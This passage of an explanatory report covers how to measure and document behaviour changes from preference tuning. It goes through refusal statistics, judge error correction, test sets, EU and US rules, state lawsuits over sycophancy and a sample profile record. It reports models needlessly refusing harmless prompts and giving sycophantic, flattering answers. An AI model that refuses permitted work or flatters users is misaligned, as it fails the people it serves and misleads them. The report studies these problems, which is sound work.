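Some of the 70 changes may be chance, because a model can answer a prompt on one run and refuse it on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, switched between refusal and compliance across five runs at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely token. At temperature 1, the range was 12% to 24%. Some of the switching came from the judge's inconsistency. A tester can measure the rate of chance switching by running the untuned model twice on the same prompts. Chance switches should occur about equally in both directions, so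 they add noise but shouldn't raise B by themselves.

Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor way to reduce random variation in the test because it can hide refusals. A model that refuses a prompt 40% of the time in ordinary use might never refuse it at temperature 0. Miller recommends sampling several answers to each prompt and averaging their scores. In his example, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers could cut it by more than two-thirds.

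Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, the noise from sampling answers is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated answers reduced the smallest detectable difference between them from 11 points to between two and four.

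### Choosing the test sets

No single test set covers all three behaviours.

| What it tests | Test set | Contents | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | XSTest | 250 hand-written safe prompts, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", and 200 unsafe ones | One answer moves B by 0.4 points, and some developers train on these prompts |
| Over-refusal | OR-Bench | 80,000 harmless prompts that look toxic, in ten categories | The prompts are all borderline, so B can be far higher than in ordinary use |
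| Harmful requests | HarmBench | Requests for help with cybercrime, weapons, disinformation and other harms | Judges disagree about which answers are harmful |
| Abstention | AbstentionBench | 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, missing details or false premises | Abstaining too often goes unnoticed unless the tester also counts abstentions on answerable questions |
| Calibration | TriviaQA, MMLU-Pro or another set with known answers | Factual or exam questions | Results on short answers may not carry over to long ones |
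| Sycophancy | SycophancyEval | Requests for feedback on a user's text, and challenges to the model's answers | A stubborn model scores well even if it also ignores users who are right |

Versions of OR-Bench and XSTest differ. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 962 hand-filtered prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest, and fixed the dataset versions so that later runs would use the same prompts.

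A developer can't assume that a more capable model will be better at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models and found that size made little difference. Fine-tuning for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the expected calibration error depends on how the tester divides the confidences into bins, and that stated confidence depends on how the tester asks for it in the prompt. They also cite evidence that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The tester therefore has to use the same bins and the same prompt before and after tuning.

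Testers can make their own sycophancy test set by adding a user's wrong belief to factual questions, as the Oxford researchers did. They should also include cases where the user corrects a real mistake, so that a model scores lower if it rejects valid corrections. Testing single replies still won't reveal effects that build up over many conversations, as with GPT-4o.

The test should also include prompts from the intended use and the product's system prompt. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more when the prompt claimed legal authority, the opposite of what one might expect. A test without the legal framing would have understated how often B refuses when used by a court or law firm.

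### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

The easiest way to count refusals is to search for phrases. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* publishes its search patterns, which include phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", so anyone can repeat the count. But a phrase search misses refusals worded in ways the list doesn't cover, and OR-Bench's detector works only in English. For French and German, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* builds new lists from the models' answers in those languages instead of translating the English list.

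A model judge can recognise indirect refusals, but only if it is asked to check for refusal rather than harm. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labels a needless refusal "safe", because a refusal contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 is therefore useful for finding harmful answers but can't measure B.

If a tester knows how often a judge is wrong, a standard formula can correct the rate. Let $s_e$ be the share of refusals that the judge catches and $s_p$ the share of non-refusals that it clears. The observed rate $p$ combines real refusals with false alarms, and solving for the true rate gives

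$$p = B\,s_e + (1-B)(1-s_p), \qquad B = \frac{p + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1}$$

If the judge correctly labels 90% of refusals and 95% of non-refusals, an observed refusal rate of 15% gives a corrected rate of 0.10 divided by 0.85, or about 11.8%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 118 are refusals. The judge flags 106 of these and 44 of the 882 non-refusals, for a total of 150.

People have to label some answers to estimate the judge's two accuracy rates, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

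$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-B)^2\,\dfrac{s_p(1-s_p)}{m_0} + B^2\,\dfrac{s_e(1-s_e)}{m_1}}{(s_e+s_p-1)^2}$$

Here $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of non-refusals and refusals that people labelled. With 100 of each, the 11.8% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Most of that comes from uncertainty about false alarms, because most of the answers are non-refusals. Labelling more non-refusals and fewer refusals would narrow the margin. Lee and colleagues use a small pilot sample to choose the proportions.

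Correcting a difference between two models is riskier. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions in the example, B rises from 8.2% to 11.8%. But if the tuned model adds more caveats and the judge mislabels some of the caveated answers as refusals, it might correctly label only 91% of that model's non-refusals. The corrected rate after tuning would then be 7.4%, a small fall from 8.2% instead of a rise.

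*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data, in a comparison of two models' accuracy on biology questions. Applying one set of judge error rates to both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. People therefore need to label answers from both the original and the tuned model. With paired prompts, they can start with the 70 changed outcomes and then check a sample of the rest for changes the judge missed.

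No formula can correct an observed failure rate of 0%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about automated checks on transaction agents, where a judge that misses every failure gives the same result as a system that never fails. Only independent human labels can distinguish the two.

Judges score harm less reliably than refusal. Liu and colleagues measured how often Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers on HarmBench before and after DPO. According to one judge, the rate fell from 87.5% to 41.0%, but according to another, it rose from 23.5% to 28.5%.

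### A large audit of refusal and compliance

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied this problem on a much larger scale. They ran open-weight models on OR-Bench, XSTest, ToxiGen (hateful and harmless statements about social groups) and BOLD (mostly harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia). They collected more than 7.1 million answers at temperature 0. Two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, labelled each answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. They report testing 21 models, but their results table lists 22.

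These are some of the results on OR-Bench, according to the Llama judge:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Al Hasan and Biswas report almost no correlation (−0.03) between the rates of needless refusals and unsafe answers, and call the two effectively independent. That conclusion depends heavily on Airavata, which did badly on both. Without it, the OR-Bench figures in the paper give a correlation of about −0.38, which suggests that models with more needless refusals may give somewhat fewer unsafe answers. This correlation is still uncertain because there are so few models, but the table clearly shows that neither rate can substitute for the other.

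The choice of test set also had a large effect on the measured refusal rate. Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench but only 1.6% on XSTest. The XSTest figures may be too low, because they are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests that the researchers divided by all 450 prompts instead of just the 250 safe ones. If so, Airavata's rate was 2.8%, and Llama-3-8B's was 7.6% instead of 4.2%.

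The two judges largely agreed on needless refusals (a correlation of 0.99 across models) but much less on unsafe answers (0.36). They disagreed most about answers that combined a disclaimer with some help. One of the researchers checked 50 cases in which the judges had supposedly disagreed, and sided with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. Those counts can't both be right if the judges disagreed in all 50 cases, so the check is weak evidence of which judge is better. Both judges were also among the models tested.

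A developer should break results down by the groups and subjects that users write about, because a single score for the harmless prompts in OR-Bench or ToxiGen doesn't show differences between groups. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, refused 8.6% of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall but 16.3% of those about Jewish people.

In the audit, models from the same family behaved alike, which Al Hasan and Biswas take as a sign that post-training matters more than architecture. But models in a family also share pretraining methods, and the differences between families were not statistically significant. The audit compared only finished models, so it can't show what preference tuning did to any of them.

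### Other seeds and other languages

The interval from 1.4 to 4.6 points describes one tuned model, and retraining with a different random seed could give a different result. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for three training recipes on Qwen3-8B and found differences of up to eight points in over-refusal on XSTest, but at most 2.3 points in unsafe answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that, in the most extreme case, changing the seed moved a small Llama model's harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.82. Zbib and colleagues saw much less variation when they repeated their selected SFT runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.6 points for B and 1.1 for H.

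None of those three comparisons used DPO. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* has a suitable design for a DPO comparison, with 15 runs across five seeds that differ only in the preference file and the seed. A developer who releases one checkpoint mainly needs to test that checkpoint. The developer needs several seeds to claim that a change to the data caused an improvement, or when planning to retrain the profile later.

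Separate tests for each language and script should include harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. In Arabizi, the Llama model in the Arabic study refused 49.6% of harmless prompts before supervised fine-tuning and 57.1% afterwards. Testers who convert prompts into another script should check the converted versions, because reviewers in that study found that two of 30 Arabizi prompts were invalid or had changed meaning.

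### When the subject changes

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested whether the effects of preference tuning carry over to new subjects. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B with SFT and five preference methods: DPO, KTO, ORPO, GRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF). They tested three changes of subject: from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from cybercrime prompts to prompts about violence.

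On summaries, the measure was how often a judge preferred the model's version to a human-written one. These are the results for Llama after training only on Reddit data:

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

DPO and GRPO did about equally well on news, and both did much better than SFT alone. DPO's win rate was 32 points lower on news than on Reddit posts, a larger gap than GRPO's, because DPO did so well on Reddit posts. The researchers conclude from this gap that DPO over-specialises, but DPO did not make the model's news summaries worse. A developer who tested only on Reddit posts would still expect far too much from the DPO model elsewhere.

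The DPO model seemed to do almost as well on cooking questions as on engineering ones until the researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style. Its win rate on cooking questions then fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. The model had explained roast turkey in the style of an engineering answer, and the first judge had rated that as helpful.

Karouzos and colleagues also trained models on a stronger model's answers to prompts about violence. After SFT on these answers, an automatic safety filter passed 95.6% of OLMo's responses on that subject. After DPO, which used the same answers as the chosen ones, it passed only 63.1%. KTO and ORPO kept OLMo above 95%, and Llama stayed above 95% even with DPO. A developer who tested the DPO recipe only on Llama would have missed the drop in OLMo.

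After a similar use of a stronger model's answers, Llama began summarising news with stock phrases such as "The article discusses" and "The author argues". The pattern appeared in about 10% of its summaries, compared with 0.2% of human ones. The judge didn't mark it down, because each summary read well by itself. Counting repeated phrases across many answers would have revealed it.

Each change of subject was tested in only one direction and only in English, so these figures can't predict how much a particular profile will lose. They are still a reason to test the profile on subjects missing from its preference pairs.

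### Setting limits before seeing results

Developers should set the limits for a profile before they see its test results, because afterwards they can usually find a reason to accept them. Zbib and colleagues recommend deciding on the target, and how serious each kind of error is, before choosing a configuration. For each limit, developers should specify the test set, the judge, the largest acceptable change, and what happens if the result is uncertain.

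If the limit is a two-point rise in B, the example's interval of 1.4 to 4.6 points includes values on both sides of it. The profile would fail a rule that allows release only if the whole interval is below the limit, but pass a rule that blocks release only if the whole interval is above it. A developer who hasn't chosen a rule before seeing the results can pick whichever one gives the result they want.

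The test also has to be large enough for a good profile to pass. If 7% of prompts change outcome, with equal numbers changing in each direction, a test of 1,000 prompts has a margin of error of 1.6 points. Showing that a rise is below one point would take about 2,700 prompts. Developers who compare many checkpoints should choose one using one set of prompts and check it against the limits on another, because the best of many noisy scores is probably partly due to luck.

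How strict each limit should be depends on who the mistake harms. Needless refusals hurt people with harmless questions, especially those who write about sensitive subjects or in a script that the model handles badly. When a model helps with a harmful request, the victim is often someone who never used the model. False confidence and sycophancy hurt the user who acts on the answer, and sometimes that user's family or patients.

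Developers set the limits but suffer little of this harm directly, and they hear about it unevenly. Users complain about refusals and rate flattering answers highly, while the victim of a scam that a model helped to write cannot rate the model's answer. Developers who set limits by user satisfaction alone will therefore tend to tolerate too much sycophancy and too many harmful answers. Setting separate limits for H, harmful answers and sycophancy, and enforcing them even when satisfaction rises, would guard against this.

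## Why profile changes need documenting and what the record should contain

Limits on sycophancy or harmful answers are hard to enforce unless people can later check what the limits were and whether the profile met them. A profile record states what the developer wanted the profile to change, how the developer made the profile, and the test results from before and after the change. European law already requires parts of such a record from some developers.

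### The argument in four claims

The case for keeping a record rests on four claims:

1. Preference profiles change behaviour that affects people's safety and beliefs.
2. Capability scores and version names don't reveal the change.
3. The labels contain value judgements on which reasonable people disagree.
4. Customers can make such changes as well as developers.

If all four claims are true, people rely on models whose behaviour can change without their knowledge, and only the maker of the profile knows what changed. The maker should therefore document the change. There are serious objections to each claim and to the conclusion.

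### Safety, beliefs and ordinary product tuning

There is better evidence that profiles affect people through tone than through refusals. Warm models made more mistakes, and flattering answers left people in the Stanford study surer of themselves. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a further study in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but their well-being did not improve. The refusal experiments measured only what models wrote, so they don't show what users would have done with the extra harmful answers.

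There is good reason to require records only for profiles that reach users. A developer may run DPO dozens of times before choosing a version, and if every run needed a document, staff would soon fill in the forms without thinking. The case for exempting changes in tone is weaker. Businesses make such changes routinely without reporting them, but a profile's aim is a poor guide to its effects. OpenAI wanted GPT-6 Luna to be briefer and less flattering, and its health scores fell in the same update. A short record for every released profile, with more detail wherever a test result has moved, would keep the work in proportion.

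### Version names, scores and trade secrets

OpenAI also changed GPT-6 Luna without renaming it. The main model for paying subscribers did not change, so two people who both say they use GPT-6 may get answers in quite different tones. Capability scores would not have revealed the problems with the warm models either, since most of them kept their scores on general knowledge and maths.

Current practice is partly good enough. OpenAI published release notes and a technical report on the Luna update, and outsiders can see the drop in health scores but not the change in flattery.

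Trade secrets and security are better arguments against full disclosure. A good set of preference pairs is expensive, and competitors could train on it as soon as it was published. A list of the harmful prompts that a model still answers would help attackers. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers record the options they considered and the reasons for their choices, and publish much of their documentation. (Their "profile" is a set of risk-management practices, not a preference-tuning profile.) Developers can leave sensitive details, such as security weaknesses, out of the public version, especially if auditors can see them.

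The public record for a preference profile could contain the labelling rule and the test results, with the preference pairs shown only to auditors. A competitor would learn something about the company's taste from the rule, but could learn much of that by talking to the model. If the rule were also reserved for auditors, it wouldn't help someone choosing between two chatbots.

### Value judgements and user choice

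A labeller who prefers the cautious answer about leftover amoxicillin has decided that the risk of giving medical advice outweighs the value of stating a plain fact. A pharmacist might decide the opposite, even if they agreed with the labeller on every medical detail. In the counselling study, trained people also often disagreed about which replies kept a session focused on its goal.

One response is to leave such judgements to users. Adults can write custom instructions or switch to another chatbot, and if they like a warm model, it's not obvious that they need a long explanation of its values. Anderson and colleagues also favour user choice. They propose that every provider offer at least one optional mode designed for long-term well-being, and that users choose whether the model acts as a concierge (does the task), a collaborator (thinks with them) or a coach (challenges them).

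But they also ask for plain-language descriptions of how the modes differ, including when the model will challenge the user and how it handles uncertainty. Users choosing between "warm" and "direct" are poorly informed if nobody tells them that the warm version makes more mistakes. They will also struggle to notice this themselves, because a flattering answer looks like a good one when they can't check it. And a relative or stranger who suffers from bad advice didn't make that choice. Anderson and colleagues concede that even optional modes are somewhat paternalistic, since defaults and labels steer people.

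### Customers and the cost to small firms

The Good Vibes tutorial changed a model's voice using only 400 training questions and a hosted service. A small firm with no compliance department could do the same, but a duty to document the change could lead it to buy a finished product from a large company instead.

Most of the record takes little extra work, because a firm has to know its data, base model and settings to start the training job. Testing is the expensive part, because it can take thousands of prompts and some human labelling. The host could run a standard set of before-and-after tests for all its customers, much as OpenAI already checks tuned models for harmful content. If a small firm hasn't tested something, writing "not tested" in the record still helps whoever relies on the model. Some cost would remain, and it would be reasonable to ask less of a shop's returns assistant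 than of a service that gives medical advice.

### Whether the paperwork would do anything

The most worrying objection is that companies would write records and nothing would change. Some evidence supports this. The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers specify future changes to a model in advance. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of past and current submissions that found a persistent lack of transparency, with makers omitting technical details needed to judge the model or the change.

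*Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) uses the GPT-4o episode as an example of how a written description of intended behaviour gives a developer something to compare a model with. OpenAI withdrew the update after seeing sycophancy that conflicted with its description. However, the rule against sycophancy was already in that document when OpenAI released the update, so having a written rule did not prevent the release.

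A written rule has more effect once somebody turns it into a test. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes prompts that test each area of its behaviour document. Models helped write the prompts and short scoring notes, at least one researcher reviewed each prompt, and another model grades the answers. A profile record could work the same way if it included measured results and stated when the developer must withdraw the profile. Without those two fields, the objection is probably right.

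### What the EU AI Act and its Code require

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the authorities on request. Annex XI requires it to cover the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise for, and the type and origin of the training data, among other things. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe how they adapt them, including through alignment and fine-tuning. Free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this duty.

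These requirements clearly apply to preference tuning by the original developer. However, the documentation goes to authorities, and Annex XI doesn't list refusal rates, calibration or tone as things to measure.

The Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, is more specific about behaviour. It applies to models with systemic risk, and more than 10²⁵ training operations are enough to put a model in that class. Under Measure 7.1, signatories tell the EU's AI Office how they intend the model to operate. Chan lists four required items:

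- the principles the model should follow
- how it should prioritise different principles and instructions
- the topics on which it should refuse
- the system prompt

Companies that don't sign must still explain how they comply with the Act, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's.

The Code doesn't fix a level of detail. Chan argues that the descriptions exist to help the AI Office judge whether a company's safety measures suit the risks, so they should include any detail that could significantly affect those risks. A rule against helping people obtain chemical weapons, for example, should make clear whether the model may still give general facts about them. For the same reason, Chan would require companies to explain a conflict between principles only if it matters to systemic risk, which limits the work. OpenAI's document had more than 30 principles, which makes over 400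 pairs (Chan's figure of more than 800 seems to count each pair twice). He would also require the system prompts of all the company's own products that use the model, but generally not those that customers write.

This is one researcher's interpretation, in a policy brief without formal peer review. If it is right, a profile that changes refusals on weapons clearly falls under Measure 7.1, while one that makes a shopping assistant gushing probably doesn't. Sycophancy is a less clear case. Chan suggests that if a company tests for sycophancy, the AI Office can infer that the company intends to avoid it and ask why the description doesn't mention it.

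The bigger gap for preference profiles is that these four items describe intended behaviour. The helpfulness pairs in section 4 removed refusals, though nobody intended them to. A description of intended behaviour could be accurate and still omit such a loss, so the AI Office would have to find it in the test results elsewhere in the company's report.

### Whether a compute test catches preference tuning

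A customer who modifies someone else's model can become its provider under the EU AI Act and then has to document the modification. The European Commission's guidelines use the amount of compute used for the modification as the indicator, with a threshold, according to Afdideh and colleagues, of one-third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose a customer tunes a model with 8 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the original training took about

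$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (15\times10^{12}) = 7.2\times10^{23}$$

operations, and one-third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. The customer runs one pass of DPO on 20,000 pairs, as many as in the Arabic study, with about 1,000 tokens per pair. DPO needs about two more operations per parameter and token to run the reference model, which gives

$$8 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (2\times10^{7}) \approx 1.3\times10^{18}$$

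The run would have to be nearly 190,000 times larger to reach the threshold. No plausible preference-tuning run by a customer comes close, however much it changes refusals.

Afdideh and colleagues report a similar criticism by Hacker and Holweg, who argue that the test may miss techniques such as editing a model's stored facts or steering its internal activations, which can change behaviour substantially with almost no compute. However, a company can calculate a compute-based threshold before training. A behavioural threshold, such as a five-point change in H, would catch the right cases, but a company would learn that it had become a provider only after testing, and the result could depend on which judge it chose.

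Even below the threshold, a substantial modification of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, can bring separate obligations. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the Act gives no technical definition separating fine-tuning from other modifications, so companies have to work out how to classify a preference profile.

### US procurement and state law

In the United States, federal purchasing rules address uncertainty more directly than tone. Under an executive order of July 2025, language models bought by agencies must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Developers also must not build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A labelling rule that favours one side of a political question would be a clear example of such a judgement. The order lets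 vendors disclose these judgements through system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and discourages agencies from demanding model weights. It sets no limit on needless refusals or flattery.

California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, covers a narrow part of refusal behaviour. It requires operators to keep and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The law excludes bots that only do customer service, so Good Vibes Corp would have no duty under it.

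State officials have also pressed companies about sycophancy without relying on a law that names it. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* describes a letter in which 42 attorneys general complained of "sycophantic and delusional" answers and demanded better safeguards and testing from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The letter created no legal duty, but some of the states have since gone to court.

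### Arizona's suit against OpenAI

Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 in Maricopa County Superior Court under the Arizona Consumer Fraud Act. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*, she alleges that OpenAI concealed features that make ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic" and keep people, including minors, on the platform longer. She also alleges that ChatGPT encourages delusional thoughts and that OpenAI didn't disclose serious harms to minors.

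One allegation is about training itself. RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States Accusing ChatGPT of 'Coaching' Children* (2026) quotes a press release in which Mayes accuses OpenAI of "embedding a trained tendency toward agreement that overwhelms existing safety guardrails". A court would have to test these claims.

Seven other states sued on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the eight states share counsel and that their complaints contain long identical passages, so the number of suits adds little to the evidence. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages.

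OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and would keep working with experts and the states. The response, as Xinhua reports it, covers protections for young people but not the claim that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to agree too readily.

*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) presents the state suits against OpenAI as an example of states using consumer law before any federal AI rules exist. The states argue that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable people to serious risks. Under that theory, a gap between what a company knows about a profile and what it tells customers could matter even where no law mentions tone.

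A record can show that a company tested for sycophancy and acted on the result, but it can also show that the company knew about a problem and released the model anyway. Under a voluntary system, the companies with the most to hide would therefore tend to keep the fewest records, which is an argument for making at least the basic fields compulsory.

### OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is the best-known public description of intended model behaviour. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The revision of 29 October 2026 organises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should be open about what they know and don't know.

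The revision also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. An earlier version, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, had a section that defined the default conversational style as warm, empathetic and helpful. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI now argues that style should follow each user's language, culture and preferences, as shown by the user's comments and context. The revision keeps one firm rule, that a user can ask the model to take a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it guesses that the user wants to hear it.

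In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compares the old and new texts and objects to treating some of the deleted material as style. That material included guidance on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which he regards as values. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in difficult cases.

Before the deletion, outsiders could compare a new version's tone with a published default, but "adapt to the user" is much harder to check. The deletion also makes the rule against guessing what people want to hear much more important, because users' own ratings in *PRISM-X* rewarded sycophancy.

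The Model Spec has a public changelog, which most profiles lack. According to Infobae, the changelog records, for example, that controlling side effects is now a user-level principle. thezvi points out that the principle used to rank higher and that users can now override it. But the Model Spec covers OpenAI's models in general, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect it. Readers can learn from it what OpenAI wanted from GPT-6 Luna, but a record of the October update would also have to state how much the model's behavior changed.

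### Two proposals for disclosure

The 2026 taxonomy by Afdideh and colleagues approaches disclosure by describing a modification in terms of six properties, so that engineers and regulators can be sure they mean the same thing. The position paper by Anderson and colleagues also addresses disclosure, but it is mostly about what happens to users.

| Item | Afdideh and colleagues | Anderson and colleagues |
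|---|---|---|
| Technical change | What changes, how much of the model it affects, and the type of model | Not requested |
| Purpose | The goal of the change | What each mode is optimised for, such as engagement or longer-term outcomes |
| Data | The kind of data, such as preference pairs | Not requested |
| Duration | Whether the change is permanent, cumulative or temporary | Not requested |
| Effect on behaviour | Not one of the six properties | How well the model's agreement and disagreement fit the case, and whether updates shift them |

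The taxonomy is useful for recording what kind of change somebody made, but a profile record also has to include the labelling rule and the results. For example, a LoRA adapter trained with DPO updates a removable part of a language model's weights, uses preference pairs, and lasts until someone replaces it. An adapter trained on the same pairs with every label reversed would have the same description in the taxonomy, except perhaps for its stated goal. In Olmo 3, that reversal almost stopped the model from abandoning correct answers.

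Anderson and colleagues ask for test results. They want providers to rerun the same tests after major updates and compare which groups of users get agreement, pushback or refusal. A reader could then see whether a new release had become more affirming in the same situations. The information they request wouldn't help an engineer explain the change, because it includes neither the data nor the settings.

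They also want to follow up with volunteers days or weeks later, using established well-being questionnaires. They accept that such measurements are noisy and raise privacy problems, and reply that unaudited engagement figures already shape users' lives. That is a fair criticism of engagement figures, but it doesn't make the follow-up measurements reliable. They argue for a well-being mode and report no trial of one. A record can include follow-up results where a company has them, but for most profiles the tests in section 7 are a more realistic minimum.

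### A profile record, filled in

In this invented record, a tenants' advice charity runs a chatbot for renters. Its model refuses too many ordinary questions, such as how to recover a deposit, because it treats them as requests for legal advice, so the charity trains a profile called Plain Answers 2.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer more of the housing questions that the model now refuses. Keep refusals of harmful requests and keep the caveats that renters need |
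| Data source | 4,000 renters' questions, used with consent and without names; 600 questions that advisers wrote with a key fact missing; 800 harmful requests from a public set. The reference model wrote the answers to the housing questions. The public set supplied a refusal and a harmful answer to each harmful request |
| Labelling rule | For housing questions, two advisers choose the answer they would send to a client. A caveat counts in an answer's favour if the law varies or a fact is missing, and against it otherwise. Agreeing with the renter earns nothing. For harmful requests, the refusal wins. Discard pairs with two refusals |
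| Reference model | An open-weight chat model with 8 billion parameters, after SFT on the charity's past replies. Exact version and file fingerprint attached |
| Settings | DPO with a beta of 0.3, a LoRA adapter of rank 16, a learning rate of 0.000005, one pass, seed 11. System prompt 7, with no switch between profiles |
| Results before and after | In the table below |
| Known side effects | Answers are 18% shorter, and slightly fewer contain a needed caveat. Not tested: long conversations and languages other than English |
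| Approver | The head of advice, who took no part in training, on 3 November 2026 |
| Rollback condition | Remove the adapter within one working day if a monthly retest breaks a limit, or if advisers confirm that a missing caveat caused a renter to miss a legal deadline |

The charity set its limits before testing and decided that the whole 95% interval had to satisfy each one.

| Measure (number of prompts) | Before | After | Change in points, with interval | Limit |
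|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless housing questions refused (1,500) | 14.0% | 6.4% | −7.6 (−9.2 to −6.0) | Fall of at least 4 |
| Harmful requests refused (600) | 91.0% | 89.5% | −1.5 (−3.4 to +0.4) | Fall of less than 4 |
| Harmful requests given harmful answers (600) | 2.0% | 2.3% | +0.3 (−0.9 to +1.6) | Rise of less than 2 |
| Needed caveats included (400) | 88.0% | 85.0% | −3.0 (−6.1 to +0.1) | Fall of less than 7 |
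| User's wrong belief endorsed (500) | 9.0% | 10.4% | +1.4 (−0.8 to +3.6) | Rise of less than 4 |

The purpose field lists what should stay the same as well as what should change. If the charity had written only "answer more questions", a drop in refusals of harmful prompts might have seemed intended.

The data and labelling fields need enough detail for someone else to apply the rule and get similar labels. Difficult examples, such as a question in which the renter is probably right but has left out the date on the contract, help more than general principles. OpenAI found that its automatic grader was more accurate with a scoring note for each prompt, even though the Model Spec should in theory have been enough. Human labellers may well need such notes too.

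The record should include the reference model and settings so that somebody can repeat the run. It should also include the system prompt, which can change refusals by itself. Listing the reference model as "the latest version" is not enough, because a host may change or withdraw the model.

The full record should include the counts behind each percentage in the results. In the first row, 18 questions were newly refused and 132 newly answered, and a reader needs both counts to recompute the interval. The record should also name the test sets and the judge, and attach the human labels used to check the judge.

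The "known side effects" entry should include failed versions. Plain Answers 1 cut needed caveats from 88% to 74%, so the charity rejected it and added the 600 questions with missing facts. Without that record, whoever retrains the profile next year could drop those questions to save money and bring the problem back. The "not tested" entry matters too, because a colleague may later want to offer the chatbot in Polish.

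The approver should be a named person with the authority to reject the change, and preferably not the person who trained the model. The full record would include the approver's name, even if the public version gives only the job title.

A rollback condition works only if an earlier version is still available. Here the charity can remove the adapter and return to a model that refuses 14% of harmless questions, which annoys renters but is familiar to staff. A customer of a hosted service should check that the host will keep the older version available. The duty adviser also needs permission to remove the adapter without waiting for a meeting.

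## How an auditor can check a profile

An outsider can check the arithmetic in a profile record like the one for Plain Answers 2, but a dishonest developer could invent consistent numbers for a test that nobody ran. To find out whether a record is true, an auditor has to examine the preference data, the model's weights or its answers, and each supports different conclusions.

### Tracing a label back to its reasons

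A file of preference pairs normally contains labels without the reasons for them. If a model judge chose the labels, the auditor can ask it again, but a second verdict doesn't explain the first. Lyu and Rahmani address this problem in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*. Their method divides each judgement into steps and keeps a record of every one:

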